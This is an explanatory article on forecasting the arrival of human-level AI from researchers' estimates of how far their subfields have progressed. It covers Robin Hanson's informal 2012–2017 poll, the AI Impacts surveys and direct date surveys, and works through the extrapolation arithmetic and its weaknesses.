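# Forecasting human-level AI from researchers' estimates of how far their own subfields have come

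## The question, the arithmetic and what they assume

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly everything a human can do. Forecasters often survey AI researchers about when it will arrive, usually by asking for a date. A less direct method is to ask researchers how far their own subfield has come toward human ability over some stretch of years, and then work out how long the rest would take at the same pace. The economist Robin Hanson did this in an informal poll from 2012 to 2017. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, included a version of his question in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys of machine-learning researchers.

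The two methods can give very different forecasts. Hanson's poll implied that human-level AI was centuries away, while researchers who directly estimate when machines will outdo people at every task have typically given a 50% chance of it happening within decades.

"Human-level" is a loose term. According to AI Impacts (2014), it leaves open, among other things, how much the machine may cost and which human skills it must have. A machine that matches a person but costs ten billion dollars a year to run is human-level if cost is ignored, but not if the machine has to be a practical replacement for a worker. As for skills, hardly anyone cares whether the machine looks like a person. Each survey settles these points a little differently.

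### The question

A subfield is a research area within AI, such as natural language processing or robotic grasping. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the wording of the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Respondents first named the area they had worked in longest and said how many years they had worked in it (their tenure). They then pictured three levels of progress: A, where the area stood when they started; B, where it stood at the time of the survey; and C, where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". Their answer, the progress fraction, was the share of the distance from A to C that the area had covered so far.

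The progress fraction measures how much of the distance from A to human level has been covered, so an answer of 10% does not mean that software is a tenth as good as a person. In an invented example from speech recognition, the best program got 50 words in every hundred wrong when the researcher started. It now gets 41 wrong, and a human listener gets 5 wrong. The program has eliminated 9 of the 45 errors that separated it from the human, so the progress fraction is 20%, even though the program still makes about eight times as many mistakes as a person.

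Hanson recorded his poll in the blog post *AI Progress Estimate*. He put the question to people with long experience of their fields and fixed the period at twenty years. He also asked respondents to judge the field as people conceived it twenty years earlier, an instruction the 2016 questionnaire lacks. He wanted to keep them from defining the field in hindsight by whatever happened to work.

Both versions included a follow-up question about acceleration, meaning faster progress later in the period than earlier. The 2016 respondents said whether progress was faster in the first or second half of their years in the area, or about equal in both. The basic calculation doesn't use answers to the follow-up.

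*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which researchers instead estimated directly when AI would reach certain milestones. One was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The term was meant to capture the common idea of human-level AI. Some respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while others gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. A separate group answered about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

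Researchers who are asked for a progress fraction instead of a date only have to describe the past in one area, and whoever runs the survey does the forecasting. The drawback is that a single fraction such as "10%" doesn't show how uncertain the researcher is, whereas answers that give three probabilities provide a rough idea.

The endpoints also differ. Level C means roughly human ability in one area, with no condition on cost, whereas HLMI requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than people. So if a researcher's answers are consistent, a subfield that consists of a set of tasks should reach C no later than HLMI arrives. A progress fraction that implies a later date for C than the same person's HLMI forecast suggests an error in one of the two answers or in the arithmetic connecting them.

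### The formula

Suppose an area has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years. Its average speed is *f*/*T* of the whole distance per year, and 1 − *f* of the distance is left. Linear extrapolation is the assumption that the rest will go by at that same average speed, which gives

time remaining = (1 − *f*) ÷ (*f*/*T*) = *T*(1/*f* − 1).

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) describes the same calculation in words, dividing the years by the fraction to get the time for the whole distance and then subtracting the years already spent. To compare answers from different years, AI Impacts also counts the remaining time from 2020, so an answer of 10% over twenty years, given in 2012, means 180 years from 2012 and 172 from 2020. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the two later surveys,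 prints only the division. This gives the time from when the respondent started working in the area, not from the survey.

For a period of twenty years the results are:

| Progress fraction | Time for the whole distance | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 years | 80 years |
| 10% | 200 years | 180 years |
| 5% | 400 years | 380 years |
| 1% | 2,000 years | 1,980 years |

The forecasts at the bottom of the table deserve some suspicion, because small changes in a researcher's answer move them a lot. A researcher who says 5% could as easily have said 4% or 6%, since nobody measures progress to the nearest percentage point, but 4% gives 480 years and 6% gives 313. A one-point difference moves the forecast by about 80 years around 5%, about 5 years around 20%, and less than one year around 50%. (The slope of the formula is −*T*/*f*², so the effect of a small error grows with the inverse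 square of the fraction.) People also like round numbers, and a respondent might say "10%" instead of "5%" without much thought, which shortens the forecast by 200 years.

The errors are also lopsided. Lowering an estimate from 5% to 4% adds 100 years to the implied time, while raising it to 6% removes only 67. If researchers' answers scatter evenly around the true fraction, the average of their implied times will be too long. The median is safer because a single answer of 1% cannot shift it by a thousand years. When every respondent describes the same number of years, the median implied time is also the time implied by the median fraction.

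The formula stops being useful at the extremes. An answer of "less than 1%" gives an estimate of more than 1,980 years, with no upper limit, and an answer of zero progress gives no finite estimate. If a researcher thinks the area has already passed human level, the formula gives zero or a negative number. AI Impacts left answers of 100% or more out of its 2016 calculation.

The length of the period matters as much as the fraction. Progress of ten percent in twenty years leaves 180 years to go, while ten percent in five years leaves 45. When respondents have worked in their subfields for different lengths of time, as in the AI Impacts surveys, two people who give the same percentage can imply dates more than a century apart.

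### Is this an outside view?

Hanson called his extrapolation "an outside view calculation". An outside view here means a forecast based on past progress or similar cases, made without a detailed account of what remains to be done. His method qualifies because it doesn't require anyone to list the missing algorithms.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the terms "inside view" and "outside view" with Amos Tversky, might well have called this method an inside view. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he describes a team that set out to write a school textbook. After about a year it had an outline and a couple of chapters, and its members expected to finish in around two more years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the team's extrapolation from its own first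 chapters the inside view and the record of the other teams the outside view. The forum LessWrong's entry *inside outside view* gives an example of an inside view that is even closer to this method, in which a person expects to do 20% of a project a day and extrapolates linearly from that fraction to a total of five days.

So calling the method an "outside view" gives it less authority than it might seem to. A stricter outside view of AI would look at other research fields that were once similarly far from an ambitious goal, and record how many reached it and how long they took.

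### The assumptions

The question assumes that the distance from A to C lies along a single scale, so that "10% of the way" has a definite meaning. In the speech recognition example, the scale was the number of errors removed, and the program had come 20% of the way. Someone else might measure proportional cuts, so that going from 10 errors to 5 counts as much as going from 50 to 25. On that scale the same program has come only 8.6% of the way, and if the work took twenty years, the time remaining rises from 80 years to 212. The questionnaire does not specify a scale, so each respondent picks one, probably without noticing.

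A whole mind is even harder to place on one line. AI Impacts points out that human mental skills are diverse, and that a machine at least as good as a person at each of them would in practice be far better at many. Software can be past C on one skill and barely past A on another.

The question also assumes that the respondent can judge both ends of the scale. Respondents have to judge A from memory, sometimes recalling what programs could do twenty years ago, before people got used to later ones. The area has not yet reached C, and a researcher may learn how much it requires only by getting closer. An error about C is more troublesome than one about A. If human ability is twice as far from A as the researcher supposed, a progress fraction of 10% should have been 5%, and a forecast of 180 more years should have been 380.

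The extrapolation also assumes that progress is steady, which is the assumption critics dispute most. The same progress fraction can give very different forecasts if the pace varies. Suppose an area covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, 2.5 percentage points in the first decade and 7.5 in the second. Linear extrapolation from the average pace gives 180 more years. At the second decade's pace, the remaining 90 points would take 120 years. If progress keeps tripling every decade, the next two decades bring 22.5 and 67.5 points, and the area covers the remaining distance in twenty years. If progress slows, the date is later than the linear forecast. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson himself said that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay broadly similar.

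The last assumption links progress in subfields to AI as a whole. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI will arrive when the median subfield reaches human level, and says that this is an imperfect proxy. A few subfields might be enough, or some necessary subfield might not exist yet. The choice of the median greatly affects the forecast. If four researchers gave the four answers in the table above, the first subfield would reach human level in 80 years and the last in 1,980, with a median of 280.

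Whether the median is a sensible choice depends on what a subfield is. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post about Hanson's forecasts, notes that a subfield can be a set of tasks that AI has to master, such as vision. The median is then reasonable, though the slower subfields may matter more. A subfield can also be a technique that may or may not succeed, and a few successful techniques may make the rest obsolete. Slow progress in an abandoned technique would not indicate when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Impacts surveys mix the two kinds, listing "reinforcement learning" (a method of training by reward) beside "speech recognition". In their 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues accept that human-level AI doesn't require any particular share of subfields to reach human level first, but argue that it would be surprising if most researchers expected their own areas to get there far earlier or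 far later than AI in general.

### Why anyone would prefer this to a date

Asking researchers for a date is not clearly a cleaner alternative to making all these assumptions, because their answers shift with the wording. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) could presumably also do every job better and more cheaply (FAOL), yet in all three AI Impacts surveys the forecasts for FAOL were more than sixty years later than those for HLMI. It is hard to treat a date that depends so heavily on phrasing as a settled belief.

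Researchers can answer the progress question with less guesswork. Someone who has spent twenty years on robotic grasping can describe the progress made in that time without predicting budgets, hardware or what other laboratories will invent. Hanson defends the method largely by pointing to researchers' close knowledge of the unsolved problems in their subfields.

The calculation is also easier to dispute than a forecast date. When a researcher gives only a date, an outsider usually can't tell how much acceleration the researcher assumed. With a progress fraction, the extrapolation is a separate, visible step. A reader who thinks steady progress is a bad assumption can accept the researcher's 10% estimate and still reject the 180 years calculated from it.

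According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the group included the question about subfield progress because it already suspected that its question wordings carried biases it could not identify. It wanted a third way to forecast, in addition to the questions about HLMI and occupations.

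## Robin Hanson's poll, 2012 to 2017

Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames center. In the post that records the poll, he recalls that probability theory was an oddity in the field at the time. When he presented a paper on it at the main international AI conference in 1991, an audience member asked how work that used math could count as AI. Probability specialists founded their own conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), partly to have somewhere to publish.

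In August 2012 Hanson returned to UAI with a paper on prediction markets. The field had long since accepted probability, and the other talks made him think about how far AI had come in the 21 years since that 1991 paper. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote short summaries of simple videos. Human judges checked 2,247 video-sentence pairs. They judged the sentence true in 26.7% of the pairs and found that it described something important in the video in 7.9%. Hanson considered this good work on a very hard problem, but far short of what a person can do.

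Hanson himself guessed that the areas of AI related to probability, which he knew best, had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. He had noticed no acceleration, and over thirty years he saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a large step. A few other people at UAI with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. He concluded that if other areas were similar, AI had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries" at current rates.

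That conclusion is less exact than the arithmetic behind it. If a field has come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, the formula gives another 180 to 380 years for the rest. The field would have to have come about 17% of the way in that time for the formula to give one century.

Hanson thought it would be useful to survey senior people in other areas. Over the next five years he did so himself, a person or two at a time, and added each answer to the post.

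### The answers

| Year | Who answered | Subfield | Progress in twenty years | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer recorded |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer recorded |
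| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level twenty years ago | No answer recorded |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Several | No figure | No answer recorded |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early visual processing in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer recorded |
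| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level twenty years ago, now past it | No answer recorded |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that humans can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer recorded |

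Norvig, who worked at Google, agreed with both Cardie and Faltings. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while answering deeper questions still had far to go. He thought machines could already retrieve far more than people could when finding a fact or a page to match a search query.

Respondents who worked on similar problems sometimes disagreed sharply. Constraint satisfaction is the search for a solution that meets a set of conditions, such as a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. Faltings and Kautz both thought machines had reached human level at it two decades earlier. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, put progress at 10%, which implies 180 more years of work, and thought progress was slowing. Their labels may not cover quite the same work, and Rossi may have been thinking of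 the harder job of turning a messy situation into a set of conditions.

The answers on language are closer together but still imply very different dates. Cardie answered 20% in 2013, which implies human-level ability in 2093. Kautz answered 10% three years later, which implies 2196.

In the comments under the post, readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed scale. Hanson thinks intelligence consists of a vast number of tricks that are about equally hard to find. If so, it makes some sense to talk about the share found so far. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected intelligence to rest on a few deep laws instead. On his view, a field could have little to show until shortly before it succeeds, so the share covered so far would be a poor guide to the time remaining. Another reader thought an estimate of under 1% was implausibly low for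 robotic grasping.

The respondents also disagreed about whether progress was accelerating. Of the nine who addressed the question, four reported faster progress, three no change and two a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) still opens by stating that only one respondent saw acceleration. That was correct when the page first appeared in December 2014, but three more respondents reported it later. All four reports of acceleration date from 2014 or later, and three of them place it within the previous five years. A twenty-year average largely hides a change that recent. *AGI Timelines* criticizes Hanson for playing down this disagreement among the experts he relied on.

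### Whom he asked, and about what

Hanson wanted people who had spent about twenty years in their field. They remember what its programs could do when they started and don't have to work it out from old papers. The requirement also excludes newcomers, who may have seen only an unusually good or bad few years, and gives every answer the same twenty-year period.

In a 2020 email that AI Impacts quotes, Hanson described the minimum experience as twenty years. In his post, he mentions that much personal experience only for the UAI attendees, Shanahan, Hall and Cardie. For most of the others, he gives the period they were describing but not how long they had worked in the field.

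Requiring at least twenty years in a subfield excludes everyone whose subfield is younger than that, and progress may be fastest in young subfields. It could also bias the sample toward stubborn problems, because researchers tend to move on once they solve the problem they were working on.

The instruction to judge a field as people conceived it twenty years earlier addresses a different bias, the overcounting of successful problems that have since split into many fields. Suppose that ten problems looked equally important in 1992. By 2012 researchers have covered half the distance on one of them and 5% on each of the other nine. The success attracts so many people that the first problem splits into ten fields. A poll of one person per field in 2012 would then reach ten people who report 50% and nine who report 5%. The median would be 50%, which leaves twenty years to go at the same pace.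 A poll that used the 1992 list would have a median of 5%, which leaves 380 years.

Hanson added this instruction to the post on October 4, 2013, in the same entry that records Faltings's answer. Six answers in the table date from that day or earlier, so the people who gave them may never have heard the instruction.

Using the old list also preserves old mistakes. *AGI Timelines* points out that some changes in how researchers divide up AI are fads, but others reflect what they have learned. It gives the example of genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating mutation and natural selection. They were once fashionable but looked fairly obsolete next to neural networks by 2016. According to the post, AI was so immature twenty years earlier that many of its subfields were probably dead ends.

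Neither precaution corrects for how Hanson found his respondents. He asked people he happened to meet, including conference speakers, fellow guests at closed workshops and people who came to his talks. This is a convenience sample, and nobody knows which way it is biased. People at the Singularity Summit or a conference on artificial general intelligence might be more hopeful about AI than most researchers, while those who choose to attend a talk by Hanson might share his doubts. The post doesn't include the number of people he asked who didn't answer.

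Hanson may also have influenced the answers. His own guess of 5–10% was at the top of a public post from the beginning, and he may have mentioned it when he asked people the question. Nine of the fifteen answers other than Norvig's fall within that range, and eight of those nine are exactly 5% or exactly 10%. The answers may accurately reflect how far these fields had come, but respondents who had heard his guess or chose a round number would have produced the same pattern.

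Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cited "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a group chosen without objective criteria. He had similar complaints about almost every other survey of AI timelines. In most of them, the participants either weren't AI scientists or were enthusiasts for human-level AI.

Two of the answers hardly fit the poll. Meese studies human vision, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand the eye and brain rather than how well machines see. Boden, who had published a book on AI in 1977, gave 5% for no particular subfield.

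### Where the 372 years come from

AI Impacts later summarized the poll as a median of 372 years from 2020, which puts human-level AI in 2392. The steps below, reconstructed from the published table, give the same figure.

Norvig gave no number, which leaves fifteen answers. The table lists the time remaining for each, counted from 2020. In two answers, constraint satisfaction is already at or past human level, so these go at the bottom of the order.

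| Place in order | Answer | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Faltings and Kautz on constraint satisfaction | Already reached |
| 3 | Cardie, 20% | 73 |
| 4–6 | Shanahan, Rossi, and Kautz on language, 10% | 172, 175 and 176 |
| 7 | UAI attendees, 5–10% | Between 172 and 372 |
| 8 | Mitchell, 5% | 372 |
| 9–12 | Meese, Boden, Kelley and Legault, 5% | 374, 375, 375 and 376 |
| 13 | Hall, under 1% | More than 1,973 |
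| 14 | Dollar, under 1% | More than 1,974 |
| 15 | Husfeldt, under 0.5% | More than 3,977 |

The median of fifteen values is the eighth, which is Mitchell's 5% from 2012:

20 ÷ 0.05 − 20 − 8 = 372.

Some of the judgment calls make little or no difference to the median. The UAI attendees gave a range of 5% to 10%, and the eighth value, which is the median, is 372 years wherever their answer falls in that range. AI Impacts entered Hall's answer as 1%, although Hanson had recorded "less than 1%", but either figure falls near the end of the order, so the median stays the same. Leaving out the two answers on constraint satisfaction, as AI Impacts did with answers of 100% or more in its 2016 survey, raises the median by only two years, to 374.

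The figure is steady because five people answered 5%, and they occupy places 8 to 12 in the ranking. But the median is place 8, at the edge of that cluster. If Meese and Boden are excluded because neither described a subfield of AI, thirteen answers remain and the median is no longer Mitchell's answer. It then depends on how one reads the UAI attendees' "5–10%". It is 176 years if they meant 10%, 372 if they meant 5%, and about 239 if they meant halfway between. Counting Norvig's agreement with Cardie and Faltings as two extra answers has the same effect. The poll therefore supports an estimate of "centuries" much better than the specific figure of 372 years.

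The result also depends on how many subfields must reach human level before AI as a whole counts as human-level. If a third were enough, the estimate would be 175 years, based on the fifth answer. Raising the requirement from half of the subfields to four-fifths adds only four years, because all the answers in between are 5%. Requiring one more subfield raises the estimate from 376 years to almost 2,000, and requiring all of them raises it to about 4,000. These last two figures are minimums, because Dollar and Husfeldt (and Hall, in Hanson's record) gave only upper limits on progress. They also rest on three people's impressions of very slow fields.

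### The poll in *The Age of Em*

Hanson used the poll in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An "em" is an emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. The book describes a society of ems and assumes they will arrive before researchers build human-level AI in the usual way, by writing algorithms. Hanson guessed that ems would take roughly a century, so his assumption required ordinary AI to take longer than that.

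In an Overcoming Bias post defending the book, he estimated that at past rates the typical AI subfield would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and that most subfields would need longer. Dividing twenty years by 10% and by 5% gives two and four centuries, which include the twenty years already spent.

Most subfields will reach human level later than the typical one does, because when the median subfield gets there, about half of the others are still short of it. A machine that could take over human work in general would presumably need more than half of the relevant skills, so it would arrive after the median date. Hanson didn't say how much later, and it can't be determined from his fifteen answers because it depends on how many subfields count as "most". Requiring twelve of the fifteen barely changes the date, but requiring thirteen adds about sixteen centuries.

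Hanson also used the estimate to work out how long the age of ems would last. He took three centuries as a middle figure and noted that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so that span would contain twenty doublings. If ems appeared halfway through, ten doublings would remain before ordinary AI caught up. He thought an em economy might double every month, so those ten doublings could take ten months. Ems would run so much faster than human brains that they would experience those months as at least a thousand years.

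Very little of this holds if ordinary AI is forty years away, because AI would then arrive before ems, and the age of ems might never begin. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the blogger Scott Alexander, made this point. AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, sooner than Hanson expected ems, and Hanson knew this. Alexander gave Hanson's own estimate for AI as at least 400 years, which is the top of the range on Hanson's blog.

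### What researchers said when asked for a date

The best-known survey of dates from those years ran at about the time Hanson's poll began. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report the answers of 170 people from four groups, whom they contacted in 2012 and 2013. They too asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but they set a lower bar than the later AI Impacts surveys, because the machine only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, with no condition on cost.

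Respondents were to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, choosing any year from 2012 to 5000 or ticking a box marked "never". The median answers were:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
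| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 is weighted toward participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who make up 42% of the total. They were the most willing to reply, and they believed that the field should be working directly on human-level AI. Muehlhauser preferred the most cited authors, the only group in any survey he knew of that consisted mainly of AI scientists, wasn't dominated by enthusiasts and had an objective criterion for membership. They are also the best match for Hanson's long-serving experts, since Müller and Bostrom describe them as older and more senior than the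 average academic. Their median was 2050, but only 29 replied.

Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians. Only seven people answered "never" for the 50% chance, too few to change that median much. For the 90% chance, 28 people did, about a sixth of the sample, so the median of 2075 is earlier than it would be if "never" counted as a very late year.

People who thought the subject misguided may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues had, which doesn't support the worry that sceptics stayed away, though two people can't rule it out. Müller and Bostrom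 said their aim was to find out what experts believed, and they didn't claim that the experts were right.

Direct questions hadn't always produced dates within a few decades. Müller and Bostrom also publish results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. The organizers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a much stricter requirement than being able to do most professions, and the audience included students and theoreticians, but it also included many prominent AI researchers.

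The 2012–13 survey is hard to reconcile with Hanson's poll. The most cited authors in the survey saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, but the median subfield in the poll would not reach human level until 2392. The different targets could explain some of the gap, since a machine might handle most professions while still being clumsy at a task like robotic grasping. But almost every profession requires language, and even at Cardie's 20%, the fastest progress anyone reported in an unfinished subfield, language would not reach human level until 2093.

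On Slate Star Codex, Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers in favor of informal conversations. He also thought Hanson applied a double standard by treating the AI surveys as possibly biased. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist when brain emulation would be possible and had relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists.

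*AGI Timelines* was written partly in response. Its author agreed that careful sampling is one of the main things that separate science from wishful thinking, but added that forecasters are reluctant to use the outside view and make large errors when they ignore it. The author went back to the work of Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver, two well-known writers on forecasting, and found no reason in either to always favor one consideration over the other. The post concludes that it is better to have both estimates. Its author still gave Hanson only about a 15% chance of being basically right about when ordinary AI would arrive, even granting his assumptions about ems.

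Hanson's answer to the conflict was that long-serving researchers know much better how far their field has come than when it will finish. His poll couldn't test that, because he didn't ask respondents for a date. The two surveys came closest to each other in December 2012, at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, where Shanahan gave Hanson his estimate of 10%. That estimate implies human-level knowledge representation in 2192. About ten days later, Müller and Bostrom polled the participants, whose median date was 2040. Showing that anyone held inconsistent beliefs would require asking the same researchers both questions, not comparing one researcher's fraction with other people's dates.

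## The 2016 survey: progress fractions and date forecasts in one questionnaire

In May and June 2016, AI Impacts and researchers at Oxford and Yale asked about both progress fractions and date forecasts in one survey. They invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace and colleagues (2017) report that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied (21%). The organizers offered payment and left the survey's subject out of the invitation so that strong views about the future of AI would have less influence on who took part.

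Unlike Hanson's poll, this survey chose whom to ask by an objective rule, but it covered only machine learning. Hanson had answers on analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 sample named as their area. On the direct date question, at least, machine-learning researchers don't seem unusual. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh put almost the same question about HLMI to a broader group. His median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, while Grace and colleagues give 2057 for their 2016 sample.

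Respondents had also spent less time in the field, averaging 8.6 years compared with 11.1 years in a random sample of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues call the difference small, and it probably matters little for the direct date question. It matters more for the progress fractions, which imply very different dates depending on how long respondents had worked in the field.

### Three routes to a date

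Some respondents estimated directly when HLMI would arrive. Others first estimated when machines could fully take over from truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. Finally, they estimated when machines could fully take over every occupation (FAOL).

The progress fraction, with its follow-up question about acceleration, provided the third route.

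No respondent answered every question. Grace and colleagues (2025) count 259 responses on HLMI and 97 on FAOL for the 2016 survey. In AI Impacts' printout of the questionnaire, both sets of questions are labelled "1 of 7", which suggests that each person saw only one of them. The progress-fraction questions are labelled "4 of 7", as are a set on what drives AI progress and a set on disagreements between researchers. Only 111 people answered the progress-fraction questions, close to a third of the sample, as one would expect if each respondent saw one of those three sets at random.

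If the survey worked this way, those 111 people had given a date before they reached the progress-fraction questions, and about 80 of them had given one for HLMI. Their answers would make it possible to compare each researcher's fraction with the same researcher's date, which was not possible with Hanson's poll. AI Impacts instead compared group medians, which can agree even when individuals contradict themselves. For example, if one researcher's fraction implies 20 years and she forecasts 60, while a colleague's fraction implies 60 and he forecasts 20, the two methods give the same median although neither person is consistent.

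### The direct answers

Half of the respondents to the date questions supplied years for fixed probabilities, and the other half supplied probabilities for fixed years. On its results page for the survey, AI Impacts lists the median answers:

| What machines could do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 75% | 95% |
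| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon's job | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| Job that the respondent expected to be among the last | 100 | 0% | 3.5% |
| Every job (FAOL) | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 10% | 30% within 40 years |

The last entry covers 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in the questionnaire.

Both versions of the question cover the same information, so a consistent group would give matching answers. But people asked for the number of years until HLMI had a 50% chance of existing said 40, while people asked for its probability in 40 years said 30%. The gap was far larger for the job of AI researcher, which half the sample gave a 50% chance of being automatable in 50 years and the other half gave 10%.

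Asking about fixed years led to later forecasts for most of the occupations and most of the narrower tasks in the survey. Truck driving was an exception, as both groups gave it a 50% chance within ten years. Another was transcribing accented speech in a noisy room, which the group asked about fixed years gave a 65% chance within ten years, compared with 50% from the other group. AI Impacts had seen the general pattern before, when it tested the questions on workers from an online task marketplace, so it is not unique to AI researchers.

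One possible reason is that the fixed-probability version presupposes that the event will happen. Respondents must name a year when HLMI will be 90% likely, whereas the other version lets them put the chance of HLMI in 20 years at zero. This would explain why the effect is strongest for remote events and sometimes disappears for near ones, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. The forecasting research that Grace and colleagues consulted also doesn't settle which version is more accurate.

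They therefore combined the two by fitting a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three points and averaging the curves. The average reached 50% after 45 years for HLMI and after 122 years for FAOL. Most accounts of the survey repeat these figures. The 40 and 90 years in the table are plain medians from the fixed-probability half.

Even the 40-year median was later than earlier surveys had suggested. In a blog post about the results, AI Impacts notes that those surveys had put the date for a 50% chance of something like HLMI between 2035 and 2050. The later date was surprising because machine learning had advanced quickly since then. The stricter definition of HLMI may partly explain the difference. AI Impacts had adopted it because it feared that people had been picturing a fairly low level of performance.

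Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Grace and colleagues averaged the forecast curves by the region where respondents took their first degree. The average curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 30 years for those who studied in Asia and in 74 years for those who studied in North America.

### Every task and every job

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is harder to explain than the effect of fixing the years. Among respondents who gave years, the medians are 50 years apart. Among those who gave probabilities, the chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. The HLMI median is also earlier than the median for the single job of AI researcher, although a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do AI research.

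Grace and colleagues list several possible causes in a 2024 preprint, without claiming to know which is right. Respondents may not think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. They may picture physical work when they read "occupation" and mental work when they read "task". Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only what was feasible. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without a major disruption, so people who expected a war or a collapse might have given later dates for FAOL.

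The last of these could hardly account for the whole gap. It would move a median by 50 years only if a large share of respondents expected a disaster big enough to hold AI back for decades, and had it in mind while answering a question about truck drivers and surgeons that didn't mention one.

The sequence of questions about occupations seems a more likely cause. A respondent who has just named a job that machines won't be able to do for 100 years can't consistently say that they will be able to do every job in 40. Respondents to the HLMI question never had to think about which job would be hardest to automate. They may have imagined a single machine that masters everything at about the same time, whereas the FAOL respondents had pictured jobs being automated one after another, with the last one setting the date.

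Under the second picture, "every" is a demanding requirement. If ten tasks each had an independent 50% chance of being automated within 40 years, the chance that all ten would be automated by then would be about 0.1%. Real tasks are not independent, because a method that works for one often works for others. How much later FAOL should come than the automation of the typical job depends on how strongly the tasks are linked, and the survey has no question about that.

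Working through examples did not make the answers fully consistent either. In the table, the median for automating every job (FAOL) is 90 years, while the median for one of the last jobs to be automated is 100. Automating every job includes automating that one, so the FAOL median could not be lower if the same people had answered both questions consistently. The 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues gives 100 years for FAOL instead of 90, which would remove the contradiction. Both figures are still far from the HLMI median.

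### The date implied by the fractions

In April 2020 AI Impacts published an analysis of the progress fractions, written mainly by Asya Bergal. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers and extrapolated each one linearly. The median time to human level was 36 years from 2020, or 2056. The direct HLMI question had a median of 40 years from 2016, also 2056.

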